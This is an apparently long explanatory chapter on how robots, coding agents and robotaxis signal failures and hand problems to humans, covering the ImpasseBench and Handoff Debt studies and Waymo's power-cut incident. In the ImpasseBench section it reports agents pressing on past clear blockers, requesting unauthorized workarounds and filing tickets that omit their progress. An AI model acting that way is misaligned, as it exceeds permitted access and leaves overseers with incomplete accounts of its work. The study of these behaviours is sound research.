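A robot's *localization* is its estimate of where it is, and its *odometry* is its estimate of how far it has traveled, often based on the turning of its wheels. *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* takes the example "localization mismatch with odometry" from research on fault diagnosis. The phrase means that the two estimates disagree. An engineer could respond by checking for slipping wheels or an outdated map. A homeowner would probably learn more from "the robot is lost", the 2020 study's description of this kind of fault, and might carry the robot back to a place it recognizes.

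The plain version leaves out information the engineer needs. How much a message has to include depends on what its reader can do about the fault. Suppose a report leaves a set $C$ of possible causes, and let $r(c)$ be the best action available to a particular reader if the cause is $c$. The report is specific enough for that reader if

$$r(c) = r(c') \quad \text{for all } c, c' \in C.$$

A homeowner has to call the manufacturer whether a robot's wheel has a worn bearing or a burnt-out motor, so "a wheel has broken, contact the manufacturer" would be enough for them. The technician needs to know which it is to bring the right part. "Could not find the milk" isn't enough even for the homeowner, who can't tell whether to move a box that is in the way or go to the shop for more milk.

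A report also has to use words that its reader can act on. A homeowner who hears "occlusion" may not realize that moving a box could solve the problem. The robot can store one diagnosis and word it differently for each reader, which the computers on Flight 447 did not do for the pilots.

The user studies support plain explanations for non-experts but provide little evidence about experts. *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* deliberately excluded people who could already diagnose everything. The paper also cautions that context and history won't help every non-expert, and suggests adapting messages to individuals.

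### Messages written by language models

Fixed templates are predictable but often awkward. LeMasurier and colleagues filled theirs with names from the robot's software, which produced phrases like "pick screw". One participant asked for an explanation that sounded grammatically correct. A language model could turn the same diagnosis into natural sentences, with one version for an engineer and another for a homeowner.

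*Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) describes a system of this kind that lets users ask for a shorter explanation. When its developers read the output, they found one explanation that was unusually long and very hard to read. They recommend that anyone using the method inspect its explanations and adjust the prompts, and they acknowledge that a user study would evaluate the explanations more fully.

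Language models can also suggest how to recover, and *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) combines such suggestions with explanations. In simulated tests, the system received an image, the robot's model of the scene and a person's question, and its answers were compared with expected ones. Other prompts left out the robot's model, to test whether common sense alone would be enough. Tests like these can show whether an explanation is correct, but a correct explanation may still be too long or too technical for the person who has to act on it.

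A language model that rewords the robot's explanation might also add a plausible cause that the robot hasn't confirmed, which a template wouldn't do. For example, if the robot has established only that it couldn't detect a screw, the model might add that the bin is empty because the sentence reads better that way. A developer can reduce this risk by having the software mark each cause as confirmed or suspected, and checking that the final message keeps the distinction.

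### Length and time pressure

Context and history make a message longer. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, the full message about a hidden object had 24 words, compared with 13 for context alone and six for the failed action. Spoken at 150 words a minute, these take about 9.6, 5.2 and 2.4 seconds. The study did not limit the length of its explanations and left the balance between information and brevity for later research.

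In a kitchen, the extra seconds hardly matter. Suppose that trying the wrong remedy wastes two minutes. Adding history takes 4.4 seconds, so it saves time on average if it lowers the chance of a wrong attempt by more than

$$\frac{4.4}{120} \approx 3.7 \text{ percentage points}.$$

This calculation assumes that nothing gets worse while the person listens. In a cockpit, the delay can be dangerous. On Flight 447, a pilot first pulled sharply on the stick before a synthetic voice could have finished even the 13-word message. None of the user studies described here tested people under time pressure, so their results may not apply to a pilot or to someone whose robot is about to drop a pan of boiling water.

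The order of an explanation matters when time is short. The messages in the 2021 study put the cause last, after the history and the failed action. LeMasurier and colleagues put it first, so a person who heard only "The caddy is too far away" would know what to fix. Designers could also leave out the failed action whenever the overseer can see it.

People's stated preferences don't settle how long a message should be. Ngo's participants agreed that explanations should be both detailed and concise, though they agreed more strongly about conciseness. In the *REX* interviews, people who considered risks to safety wanted to hear from the robot promptly, and nearly all also wanted a detailed explanation. When little was at stake, people were content with a short summary and the option to ask for more.

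A robot that can stop safely could meet both demands by giving the cause in one short sentence and keeping the history and sensor readings for anyone who asks. An aircraft in flight can't pause while its pilots ask questions, so its first message may have to state the action they should take without first explaining the cause.

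## Asking for specific help and handing over unfinished work

A system can ask for the right help without knowing why it failed. *Single Assembly Robot in Search of Human Partner*, by Knepper, Tellex and colleagues, describes a furniture-assembly robot that does this. After failing to pick up a table leg, it might ask a person, "Please hand me the white table leg near you," and carry on alone once it has the leg. The leg may have been out of reach or at an awkward angle, but the person doesn't have to find out which, since handing it over solves either problem.

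A system can also name a cause without asking for anything useful. "Left motor overheated" may be an exact diagnosis, but a homeowner can't tell from it whether to wait, clear the wheel or call the manufacturer. Participants in the household-robot studies likewise heard the cause but had to work out the remedy themselves.

Asking only for the leg works if the robot can't pick it up because of where it lies. If the gripper is worn, the robot will fail with one leg after another, and the person will keep handing legs over without learning that the gripper needs repair. A designer could guard against this by having the robot count its requests and ask someone to inspect the gripper after the third request for the same kind of help.

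### Choosing words for the listener

The assembly robot also has to make clear which leg it wants. Tellex, Knepper and colleagues (2014), in *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics*, explain how it chooses its words. Language software for robots usually works forward, from a person's sentence to the objects and actions it refers to. Inverse semantics starts with the action the robot wants and looks for a sentence that would lead a listener to that action. To predict what a listener will understand, the robot uses a probabilistic model that links words and phrases to things in the world. In simplified form, it chooses

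$$\Lambda^* = \arg\max_{\Lambda} P(\gamma^* \mid \Lambda, M),$$

where $\Lambda$ is a possible sentence, $\gamma^*$ is the action the robot wants and $M$ is its model of the surroundings.

Suppose there are three legs in the room: a white one on a black table, a white one on the floor and a black one on the black table. The robot wants the first. If a listener picks at random among the legs that fit the description, the chances of getting the right one are:

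| Request | Legs that fit | Chance of the right leg |
|---|---|---|
| "The leg" | 3 | 1 in 3 |
| "The white leg" | 2 | 1 in 2 |
| "The leg on the black table" | 2 | 1 in 2 |
| "The white leg on the black table" | 1 | Certain |

A robot that asks for "the white leg on the black table" needs both the color and the location, because each rules out a different wrong leg. If somebody took the black leg away, "the leg on the black table" would be enough. The best request therefore depends on what else is in the room, and a designer can't write it in advance. Sometimes a less specific request is better. If both white legs fit the table the robot is building, it should ask for "a white leg" and let the person take the nearer one.

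The calculation is only as accurate as the robot's model of its surroundings. If someone has moved the leg to the floor since the robot last looked, "the white leg on the black table" no longer describes anything in the room.

Tellex and colleagues tested the method in an online evaluation of the sentences and in a user study of the whole system. They found that people helped more effectively when the robot used this method than when it made *static* requests, which don't adapt to the situation. The comparison doesn't show whether people would have helped even more effectively if the robot had also told them why it had failed. *Recovering from Failure by Asking for Help* (Knepper, Tellex and colleagues, 2015) describes the complete cycle, in which the robot detects a failure automatically, asks aloud for specific help and resumes full autonomy once the person has fixed the problem.

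### The alarm rule in process plants

Engineers in refineries and chemical plants also link messages to actions. The main guides to industrial alarms, the standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 and the handbook EEMUA 191, reserve the word "alarm" for a condition that needs a timely response from the operator. When engineers review a proposed alarm, they record its likely cause, the consequence of ignoring it, the action the operator should take and the time available. For a tank that is filling too fast, they might record that the outlet valve is probably stuck, that the tank will overflow if the operator does nothing, and that the operator has ten minutes to close the inlet.

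If nobody can name an action for the operator to take, the condition shouldn't trigger an alarm, though the system can still log it. Operators then don't have to search for the one message that matters among dozens that need no response. The time limit lets an operator with two alarms deal with the more urgent one first. Some of these details may be in a written procedure rather than on the screen, so even a short alarm can lead the operator to a full answer.

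The rule works best for conditions that engineers can foresee. An AI agent working on an unfamiliar task will meet obstacles that nobody has written a procedure for, so it has to decide when to call for help and what to ask for.

### When an agent has enough evidence to ask

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, test this decision with a benchmark called ImpasseBench. They took 102 software bugs that an agent could in principle fix and then injected an obstacle into the environment in which the agent worked. There were twelve such *blockers*, each with an appropriate response:

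| Group | Blockers | Appropriate response |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent barriers | Read-only file system; no space to write; unreadable source code; source code the agent may not change; missing software package; loss of the sandbox early in the task | Check for ways to recover, then report what outside help is needed |
| Limits on testing | Unreadable tests; damaged Python installation; loss of the sandbox after an edit | Save useful changes and report that they are untested |
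| Temporary faults | A version-control command that fails once; a sandbox that fails twice | Try again and continue |
| Mismatch | The reported bug is already gone | Check, then report this |

The sandbox is the isolated environment where the agent runs its commands. The right response varies, so an agent can't do well by always asking for help or by never asking.

For each run, software marked the *point of sufficient evidence*, the step at which the agent had seen enough to know what was blocking it. Its rule for most blockers has up to three parts. Let $F_t$ be the longest unbroken series of failed calls up to step $t$, and $k$ the number of failures the blocker requires. Let $D_t = 1$ if the agent has seen a sign of the cause, and $R_t = 1$ if any recovery attempt the rule requires has failed. The point of sufficient evidence is then

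$$t^* = \min\{t : F_t \geq k,\; D_t = 1,\; R_t = 1\}.$$

If the agent may not change the source code, it needs one refused edit and a sign of the reason, such as a listing showing that the administrator owns the file. For a missing package, it must also try to install the package and fail. For a lost sandbox, the rule requires three failures in a row. The temporary fault produces the same error twice and then clears, so after two errors an agent could not tell it from a lost sandbox.

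The experiment covered eight models and 19,371 runs. Agents had 80 steps for each task. An agent that had not completed the repair could still finish honestly by marking its work as unverified. In half of the runs, agents also had a tool for escalating to a human and were told to use it for persistent problems they could not solve. Calling the tool ended the run and filed a ticket.

### What the escalation tool changed

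Without the escalation tool, agents had enough evidence in 98.6% of runs with a persistent barrier, on average by about the eighth step. But in the runs Chen and colleagues compared, the agents then made another 38.9 tool calls on average, and 34.0% of runs used up the budget. With the escalation tool, the average fell to 17.5 calls, and only 6.7% of runs used up the budget. Agents with the tool also requested unauthorized workarounds less often.

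The tool changed what agents did after they found the evidence, but it didn't help them find it any sooner. The instructions that came with the tool may account for part of the effect, which varied widely between models. Kimi K2.5 used up its budget in 87% of runs without the tool and 14% with it. GPT-5.6 Terra never used up its budget, even without the tool, but the tool cut its average number of calls after finding the evidence from 10.4 to 1.6. The smaller of two Qwen3-Coder models filed a ticket in only 19.7% of runs. In the rest, it usually marked its work as unverified.

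The drawback was a few premature handoffs. In 10 of 816 runs where the sandbox would have recovered after two failed calls, an agent escalated without having changed any code. Nine of these were runs of GPT-5.6 Terra, and one was a run of Kimi K2.5. In all ten, the agent first encountered the error while using its editing tool. In another 14 runs, the same two models encountered the error in the same way but kept going. All 14 produced a repair, and eight of those repairs passed the target tests. Ten of the 14 changed the code without using the editing tool again, so trying another method may work better than repeating the failed call.

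A rough calculation shows when the exchange is worthwhile. The tool prevented an exhausted budget in about 27% of runs with persistent barriers and caused a premature handoff in about 1.2% of runs with the temporary sandbox fault. If both mistakes cost the same, the tool pays for itself unless temporary faults are more than

$$\frac{27.3}{1.23} \approx 22$$

times as common as persistent ones. But an unnecessary call takes up a person's time, while an exhausted budget mostly wastes computing. If the unnecessary call costs ten times as much, the break-even ratio falls to about two. A company whose network connections often drop for a few seconds might therefore want its agents to retry more before they escalate.

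Chen and colleagues also tried to help the small Qwen model, which seldom used the escalation tool. They added a monitor to detect telling combinations of errors, such as a refused edit to an administrator-owned file. The monitor then reminded the agent of those errors and offered a ticket with the errors and attempted commands already filled in. On a separate set of tasks with five persistent barriers, escalations rose from 83 to 217 out of 510 runs.

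The experiment also tested whether asking for help led to more completed tasks. When the agent escalated, a script removed the blocker and let the agent continue with its remaining steps. The agent completed 7.6% of tasks with the tool alone and 21.8% with both the tool and the monitor. The gain came mostly from the file-permission problems the monitor could detect. The monitor had no reminder for a lost sandbox, and escalations in that condition hardly changed.

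The script restored the environment regardless of what the ticket asked for, so an agent with a vague request got the same help as one with a precise request. A human engineer would have had to work from the ticket's text. Only 108 of the 217 escalations made with the monitor met a stricter standard, which included a faithful, complete ticket and a real need for outside help. None of the 83 escalations made without the monitor met that standard.

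### What the tickets left out

Chen and colleagues assessed the tickets from the main experiment separately. They looked for what blocked the agent, how far it had got, what help it needed, and the *resume condition*, an observable state that shows work can continue. A language model rated 3,149 tickets from runs with persistent barriers. It judged that a recipient could act on 74.1% of them at once and that the other 25.9% needed some important clarification, and it rated none as useless.

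Nearly all the gaps were in the tickets' accounts of the agent's progress, which includes what it had finished, what remained and what it had tested. The rater found that 35.7% of tickets described this only partially, while 99.7% fully described the blocker, almost 100% the request and 99.6% the resume condition. An engineer who received a ticket with a partial account would know which permission to grant, but not whether the code already contained a half-finished repair.

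The form may explain part of this. It had fields for a category, a summary, evidence, attempts, the reason for needing help, the requested action and the resume condition. None was specifically for progress, so an agent could fill in every field and still leave it out. Chen and colleagues recommend that escalation tools explicitly prompt agents for saved changes, unfinished work and any test results.

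An agent that has achieved nothing should say so. When the sandbox failed early, the agent had completed as few as one command, yet the rater judged only 22.5% of Claude Haiku 4.5's tickets sufficient. Under the rating guide, an explicit statement that no repair had been saved counted, so adding a sentence such as "No files changed, no tests run" might have completed many of the insufficient tickets.

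A model's willingness to escalate and the quality of its tickets don't always go together. The last column of this table multiplies out the two, to give the share of all runs with a persistent barrier that ended with a sufficient ticket:

| Model | Runs with a ticket | Rated tickets that were sufficient | Runs with a sufficient ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 92.1% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.8% | 87.4% | 79% |
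| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.7% | 69.0% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82.0% | 76.0% | 62% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 82.0% | 52.7% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.9% | 59.9% | 41% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 49.4% | 72.4% | 36% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 19.7% | 86.9% | 17% |

The smallest Qwen model wrote good tickets but rarely sent one, whereas Kimi K2.5 sent many that were incomplete. A developer would have to treat these as different problems. An agent could also end a run acceptably by marking its work as unverified, so the last column isn't a failure rate.

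The ratings need some caution. The rater, GPT-5.6 Terra, gave its own tickets the highest marks, although it didn't know which model had written each one. Chen and colleagues have not measured whether human engineers would agree with its ratings. It saw only the task and the ticket, so it could judge whether a ticket contained the right information but not whether that information was true. The researchers tried to check the tickets' claims against the records of the runs, but withheld the resulting scores because some of the checks were faulty.

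Most of the blockers were also easy to describe because they produced explicit errors, such as "Permission denied" or "Read-only file system", which an agent could copy into its ticket. An agent that has misread its instructions, like the one that tried to save a sales report in the finance department's folder, gets no error message about the misreading. Its ticket could contain a clear blocker, a precise request and a resume condition and still lead the manager to grant the wrong permission. If the ticket also quoted the original instruction, the manager could notice that the folder doesn't match.

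### The cost of taking over unfinished work

Sometimes the recipient of a ticket has to finish the job instead of removing an obstacle. *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) measures how much extra work the recipient has to do when the first worker leaves a poor record. The recipients in the experiments were other AI agents, so the results apply only indirectly to human overseers. But using agents made it possible to repeat the same handoff with different records, which would be difficult with people.

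They had one agent start on 75 software repairs and interrupted it at fixed points: after its first change to the code, after its first test result, and after the first change it made in response to a failed test. This gave 181 unfinished jobs. A second agent, the *successor*, then took over the same code with one of four records:

- the code alone
- a full log of everything the first agent had done
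- a free-form summary
- a structured note with fixed fields

With three different models as successors, the main experiment had 2,172 runs.

Compared with having only the code, any record of the earlier work reduced the typical number of actions and tool responses by 20–59%, and the amount of text the agent taking over had to process by 42–63%. Without a record, that agent has to inspect the changed files, guess why they changed and repeat tests the first agent had already run. For all three models, this took the most work when the first agent had already responded to a failed test, because the code doesn't show what failed or why the first agent changed it.

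Success rates improved less. When a Qwen model took over from another copy of itself, it completed 46.4% of the jobs with the code alone, 52.5% with the full log and about 51% with either kind of note. The improvement from the notes was too small to rule out chance. Devstral, a weaker successor, gained more. It completed 34.3% with the code alone, 49.2% with the full log and about 44% with notes.

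Successors could also lose work that was already finished. In 61 of the 181 jobs, the interrupted code already passed the official tests, and the successor only had to leave it working. When Devstral had only the code, it ended with a failing repair in 14 of these 61 cases. When it also had a log or a note, it did so in between one and four. Finished and half-finished jobs can look alike, which is a strong reason to include test results in a handoff.

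The full log often gave the best results, but it would be a poor choice for a person. It lengthened the successor's opening instructions from about 7,000 characters to 87,000. At six characters a word and 240 words a minute, the extra text would take a person

$$\frac{80{,}000}{6 \times 240} \approx 56 \text{ minutes}$$

to read. A note added fewer than 3,000 characters, or about two minutes of reading.

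KC and Budathoki found that some short notes gave the general story but left out the exact test command or a warning that mattered for the next change. In one job, only the successor with the full log completed the repair. In another, only the successor with the structured note did, because the note identified the bug, the relevant test and the doubtful part of the first agent's solution. In a third, the structured note left unclear whether the tests had passed, and the successor that received it failed, while those with the summary or the full log succeeded.

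Successors also sometimes trusted the notes too much. They wasted effort on the first agent's interpretation instead of rechecking the code, even though their instructions told them to treat the notes as history and verify important claims. A human could easily do the same with a confidently worded ticket. A note should therefore separate what the agent observed from what it concluded, so that the recipient knows which parts to check.

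The structured notes offer one way to do this. Software filled in some fields directly from the logs and code, including the changed files, the latest test command and its result, so the agent couldn't use those fields to claim it had changed a file it never touched. The model wrote the other fields, such as its understanding of the problem, the remaining uncertainty and the recommended next step. The same method could supply much of what the ImpasseBench tickets lack, since the computer already records what the agent changed and tested.

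### Standard formats for handoffs

Companies that build agents usually design their own handoff forms, which makes it hard to move work between systems. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft from the company Brightbeam AI, proposes a common format. It defines a shared workspace where people and agents can assign tasks, review results, escalate problems and hand over work, for example at the end of a shift. Every accepted message goes into a log that participants can add to but not rewrite, so an auditor could later establish who handed over what, and when.

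The draft defines a separate kind of event for when an agent deliberately chooses not to act. In many current systems, an agent that declines to decide because it lacks the authority looks the same from outside as one that has crashed or run out of time. If the system records the difference, an overseer knows whether to make the decision or restart the program.

CHAP also lets an agent ask a question without handing over the whole task. A *whisper* is a narrow question with a fixed set of answers, a deadline and a default that applies if nobody replies in time. Robotaxis send somewhat similar questions to remote staff. An agent handling a complaint might ask whether to refund the customer or replace the product. The person doesn't have to read the whole case or write instructions, and the agent doesn't have to wait indefinitely. The default needs care because it lets the agent proceed without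 a human decision. In the complaint example, waiting is a safer default than paying a refund that the company can't easily recover.

A standard format can't ensure that a handoff is complete or true. Shahid and colleagues let the companies that use the protocol decide what the contents mean, and acknowledge that it offers no defense against an agent that invents a reference or a person who approves work without reading it. Two versions of the software, in different programming languages, pass the same set of tests. The tests show that systems can exchange the messages reliably, but not that the messages help people recover from failures faster.

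### A sample ticket

The ticket below is an invented example based on these findings. A coding agent has to fix a program that crashes when its input file is empty, but it may not change the source code. The ticket quotes the instruction in case the agent has misread it, and separates a suspected cause from confirmed facts. It also includes a consequence and a time limit, which come from the alarm rule and aren't on the ImpasseBench form.

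| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Blocker | The instruction was "Fix the crash in parser.py when the input file is empty." The agent cannot save changes to parser.py because the administrator's account owns the file. |
| Evidence | Step 4: saving the file returned "Permission denied". Step 5: a file listing showed the administrator as owner. Step 6: the system refused a request to change the file's permissions. |
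| Progress | Confirmed: the program crashes on an empty file. Suspected cause: it reads the first line without checking that there is one. The agent has written a repair and saved it separately as fix.patch, but has not applied or tested it. No existing file has changed. |
| Request | Give the agent's account permission to change parser.py, and no other file, by noon on Thursday. The new version goes to customers that afternoon and will crash on empty files without the repair. |
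| Resume condition | The agent's account can save a change to parser.py. The agent will then apply fix.patch and run the tests. |

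## When the human can look for themselves

The sample ticket has to be complete because the engineer who reads it may have no other information. A remote assistant for a robotaxi can see the street through the car's cameras, and may need only a short question. Whether a system has to explain its failure therefore depends on what its overseers can find out for themselves, what they already know and how much time they have.

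A household robot's report was specific enough if every cause it left open called for the same action. This test needs one change for an overseer who can look. Let $C$ be the causes that the signal leaves open, $L$ the causes that fit what the overseer can see in the time available, and $r(c)$ the overseer's best action if the cause is $c$. The overseer knows enough to act if

$$r(c) = r(c') \quad \text{for all } c, c' \in C \cap L.$$

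A more detailed message reduces $C$, and a better view reduces $L$. If a tree has fallen across the road, one camera image is enough to show the problem, so the car only needs to signal that it has stopped. The vacuum cleaner's owner could look too, but the flour was on the underside of the robot, so a glance at the kitchen floor ruled out very few possible causes.

### What a remote assistant sees

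Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes how the company's driverless taxis get help. A car that meets an unusual row of cones may ask a remote assistant which lane the cones close. The assistant can watch live video from the car's exterior cameras, rewind it, and view a 3D picture of what the car perceives. They can then indicate the closed lane, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path.

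With both views, an assistant can diagnose some faults that the car hasn't reported. If the video shows an empty lane and the 3D picture shows an obstacle in it, the car has probably detected something that isn't there.

The question about the cones doesn't explain why the software couldn't interpret them, and the assistant doesn't need to know. Like the assembly robot's request for a table leg, the question covers only what the machine needs to continue. An engineer who wants to prevent the question from recurring does need the cause, but can look for it later in the car's records.

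According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The median time for data to travel one way between a car and an assistant is about 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 for those abroad. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo said that the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds", and that the cars resolve most of their questions before an answer arrives.

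All these figures are self-reported. The letter describes an outside audit of the program as a check of training and procedures, not of response times. Waymo declined to tell the senator how often its cars ask for help, calling this a trade secret. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven companies that develop self-driving vehicles, found that none would disclose this number. An average response time of a few seconds also reveals little about the worst days, when many cars need help at once.

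### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog and delays that added to the congestion.

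Fortune (2025) described videos of cars that stopped abruptly with their hazard lights blinking, some in the middle of intersections, where other drivers had to swerve around them. Hazard lights are a generic signal, so people on the street could not tell that the cars were waiting for an answer.

Waymo at first withheld the number of stops, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported, but disclosed it three weeks later. In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) gave this account of the day:

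| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic lights fail. The cars cross dark signals without notable problems for several hours. |
| About 5:00 pm | Confirmation requests rise well above their usual level, and assistants take longer to answer. Some cars wait at intersections. |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up efforts to park the cars or recall them to its depots. |

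Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of the company's cars spent some time in the affected area, and the fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported over 1,500 stalled cars, but it was probably counting stops, and one car can stop several times. The 1,593 stops also include some in ordinary traffic jams, so the total overstates the effect of the dark signals.

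The delays had serious consequences. SFCTA reports that Waymo's cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

There is good evidence that the assistants had too many requests. Waymo has repeatedly admitted this, against its own interest, and the delays fit that account. But nothing published so far shows that unclear requests caused the backlog. A request to confirm that a car may cross at a dark signal is very clear. Waymo's remedies also address the number of requests, not their wording. The company can now mark an area as blacked out, so cars there send fewer requests, and an internal alert goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase.

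Other causes may have contributed. Soon after the event, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith offered several possibilities in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, which he labeled as speculation. He suggested that the cars might have lost their wireless connection or rejected the assistants' recommendations, or that the company's software might have queued the requests badly. Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, and Dnistran (2025), in *Here's Why Waymo's Robotaxis Freaked Out During The San Francisco Outage*, asked Waymo whether slow mobile data had played a part. Waymo's filing attributes the slow answers only to the volume of requests.

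### How extra seconds turn into a queue

Unclear requests could still cause a backlog on another day. Waymo publishes neither the number of requests nor the time each one takes, so the following figures are invented, apart from the 70 assistants. Suppose that all 70 work on requests from one city without a break. If each request takes 30 seconds, together they can clear

$$70 \times \frac{3600}{30} = 8{,}400 \text{ requests an hour}.$$

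If each request takes 90 seconds, perhaps because the assistant has to rewind the video to find out what the car needs, the team can clear only 2,800 an hour. When 4,000 requests arrive every hour, the first team is busy less than half the time, while the second team's queue grows by 1,200 an hour. After one hour, a car sending a new request would wait about 26 minutes because 1,200 requests are ahead of it.

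The queue starts to grow when the average request takes longer than

$$\frac{70 \times 3600}{4000} = 63 \text{ seconds}.$$

A team that normally needs 30 seconds per request could therefore spend up to 33 seconds more on each one without falling steadily behind. It might not notice the effect of unclear requests for months, until a day with more of them than usual.

A company could also deal with the slower requests by having 100 assistants on duty instead of 70, or by preventing 30% of the requests. After the power cut, Waymo reduced the number of confirmations its cars request. Its representatives also told the city that it had improved staffing for major incidents, but they gave no numbers.

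The example ignores the fact that a car already waiting probably doesn't send more requests, so a real queue can't grow much longer than the number of cars. If all 829 cars had been waiting at once, each of 70 assistants would have had about 12 requests to answer. The last car would have waited about 6 minutes if each request took 30 seconds, or 18 minutes if each took 90. But waiting cars also block traffic, and other cars may then ask how to get past them. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in the pictures from San Francisco. Freeing one car at the front of a jam could release several behind it, so the order in which assistants answer requests matters as well as their speed.

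What a car does when nobody answers also matters. Allison Drutchas, an attorney for Waymo, told a federal safety forum that the company had learned to let its cars proceed without a response in some situations, according to Axios. In San Francisco, their default had been to wait. Waiting is cautious for one car at one intersection, but it becomes dangerous when hundreds of cars do it at the same time. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Senator Markey that if a truck's request goes unanswered, the truck performs a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway.

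However, letting a car proceed without an answer removes a check. To weigh the benefit against the risk, regulators would need to know how often an assistant's answer changes what a car does. Senator Markey asked for this figure too, and Waymo withheld it.

### The person standing next to the car

Early on 1 March 2026, a gunman opened fire in Austin, Texas, and a Waymo car that was picking up a passenger nearby blocked an ambulance. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* describes a bystander's video of the car stopped across the road partway through a U-turn. A woman pleads with it to go. A police officer scans a QR code on its side to contact Waymo, gets in after about 30 seconds, and takes nearly another minute to switch off the automated driving system and drive the car into a parking garage.

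The whole episode took less than three minutes, according to Waymo. The ambulance found another route, and police reported no serious consequences.

The people around the car could see the ambulance and where the car should go, but they had no way to control the car. Knowing why it had stopped would not have helped them move it. Remote assistants can see what the car perceives and send it advice, but Waymo's assistants don't normally drive the cars. The company has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour, but it told Senator Markey that nobody had used it outside training.

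Tesla gives its remote operators more control. As a last resort, they may drive a car directly at up to 10 miles an hour. The company justifies this partly by how long a first responder or its own staff would take to arrive. Remote driving is more sensitive to connection delays, because the human has to steer around whatever is there at that moment.

During the San Francisco power cut, city staff had trouble reaching Waymo. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline for first responders. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the city called that line 31 times. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie texted the company at 5:46 pm, shortly before it suspended service, to say that one of its cars was blocking a fire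 truck.

Reaching an assistant did not always help. The fire department's deputy chief told a city hearing that remote staff sometimes can't move a car, so firefighters have to do it themselves. During the power cut, Waymo counted 62 manual retrievals by its roadside crews or tow trucks, and two cases in which first responders moved a car.

City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), a presentation based on earlier incidents, describes eye contact, simple gestures and talking in person as much faster than the substitutes that driverless cars offer. A firefighter can wave a human driver out of the way in seconds. With a driverless car, the firefighter may have to find a phone number or a code, wait for a reply and describe a scene that the car's cameras are already recording.

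Remote help can also be slow when it is available. Axios reports that some cars from Zoox, another robotaxi company, got stuck in an area of Las Vegas blocked by police activity. Freeing them took about ten minutes, even with remote assistants helping.

### What regulators have asked for

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the power cut showed the need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote help. KQED reports that AB 1777, a California law passed in 2024, requires companies to have a phone line by 1 July 2026 on which first responders can reach a human within 30 seconds. Such a line would have spared the dispatcher most of the 53 minutes, but the person who answers may still be unable to move the car.

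The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that staff also asked Waymo for more information on how it protects riders during disruptions. Waymo described its incident response teams, operational measures and communication with riders, and the staff approved its expansion on 14 August. San Diego's transit agency had cited the San Francisco power cut in objecting that stalled cars could block streets and trolley tracks. The staff ruled this objection outside the scope of their review because another state agency oversees safety on the road.

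Waymo is extending remote help to new situations. A recall report from the federal road safety agency, NHTSA (2026), covers software that didn't handle freeway construction zones well enough. The remedy includes better recognition of these zones and more scope for remote assistance when a car enters one.

### A clear question and a wrong answer

An overseer with cameras and a precise question can still make a mistake. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, the car sent an assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove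 past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

The investigators have not yet determined the probable cause. The question was specific about what the assistant had to look for, so an unclear request seems unlikely to be the cause. The senator's office suggested that a slow connection might have given the assistant outdated information.

The office also used the case to challenge all seven companies' claim that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice. The claim is more plausible when the car has its own evidence against the advice, such as when an assistant proposes a path and the car detects a cyclist in it. But a car asks whether a bus has active signals because its own evidence is inconclusive, so it has little to check the answer against.

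A company could have a second assistant confirm any answer that, if wrong, would let a car do something dangerous. This would double the work for those questions, which matters if the queue is already growing.

### When the car rejects the advice

When a car rejects advice, the assistant has another failure to diagnose. Motional's *Smart Choices* describes how the company's robotaxis stop and ask for help when they can't decide between several options. An assistant draws a path, and the car checks it before moving. The car refuses a path that breaks driving rules, such as one over a curb, or one that has become unsafe in the seconds since it was drawn, such as when a pedestrian has stepped into the road. The assistant and the car then look for another solution.

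Motional's description doesn't mention whether the assistant learns why the car refused. If they don't, a rejection is a generic signal. They see that the car hasn't moved, and have to work out what to try next. The reasons that Motional and Waymo describe, along with the false obstacle mentioned earlier, call for different responses:

| Why the car doesn't follow the path | What the assistant could do |
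|---|---|
| The path breaks a driving rule | Draw a different path, or send someone to move the car |
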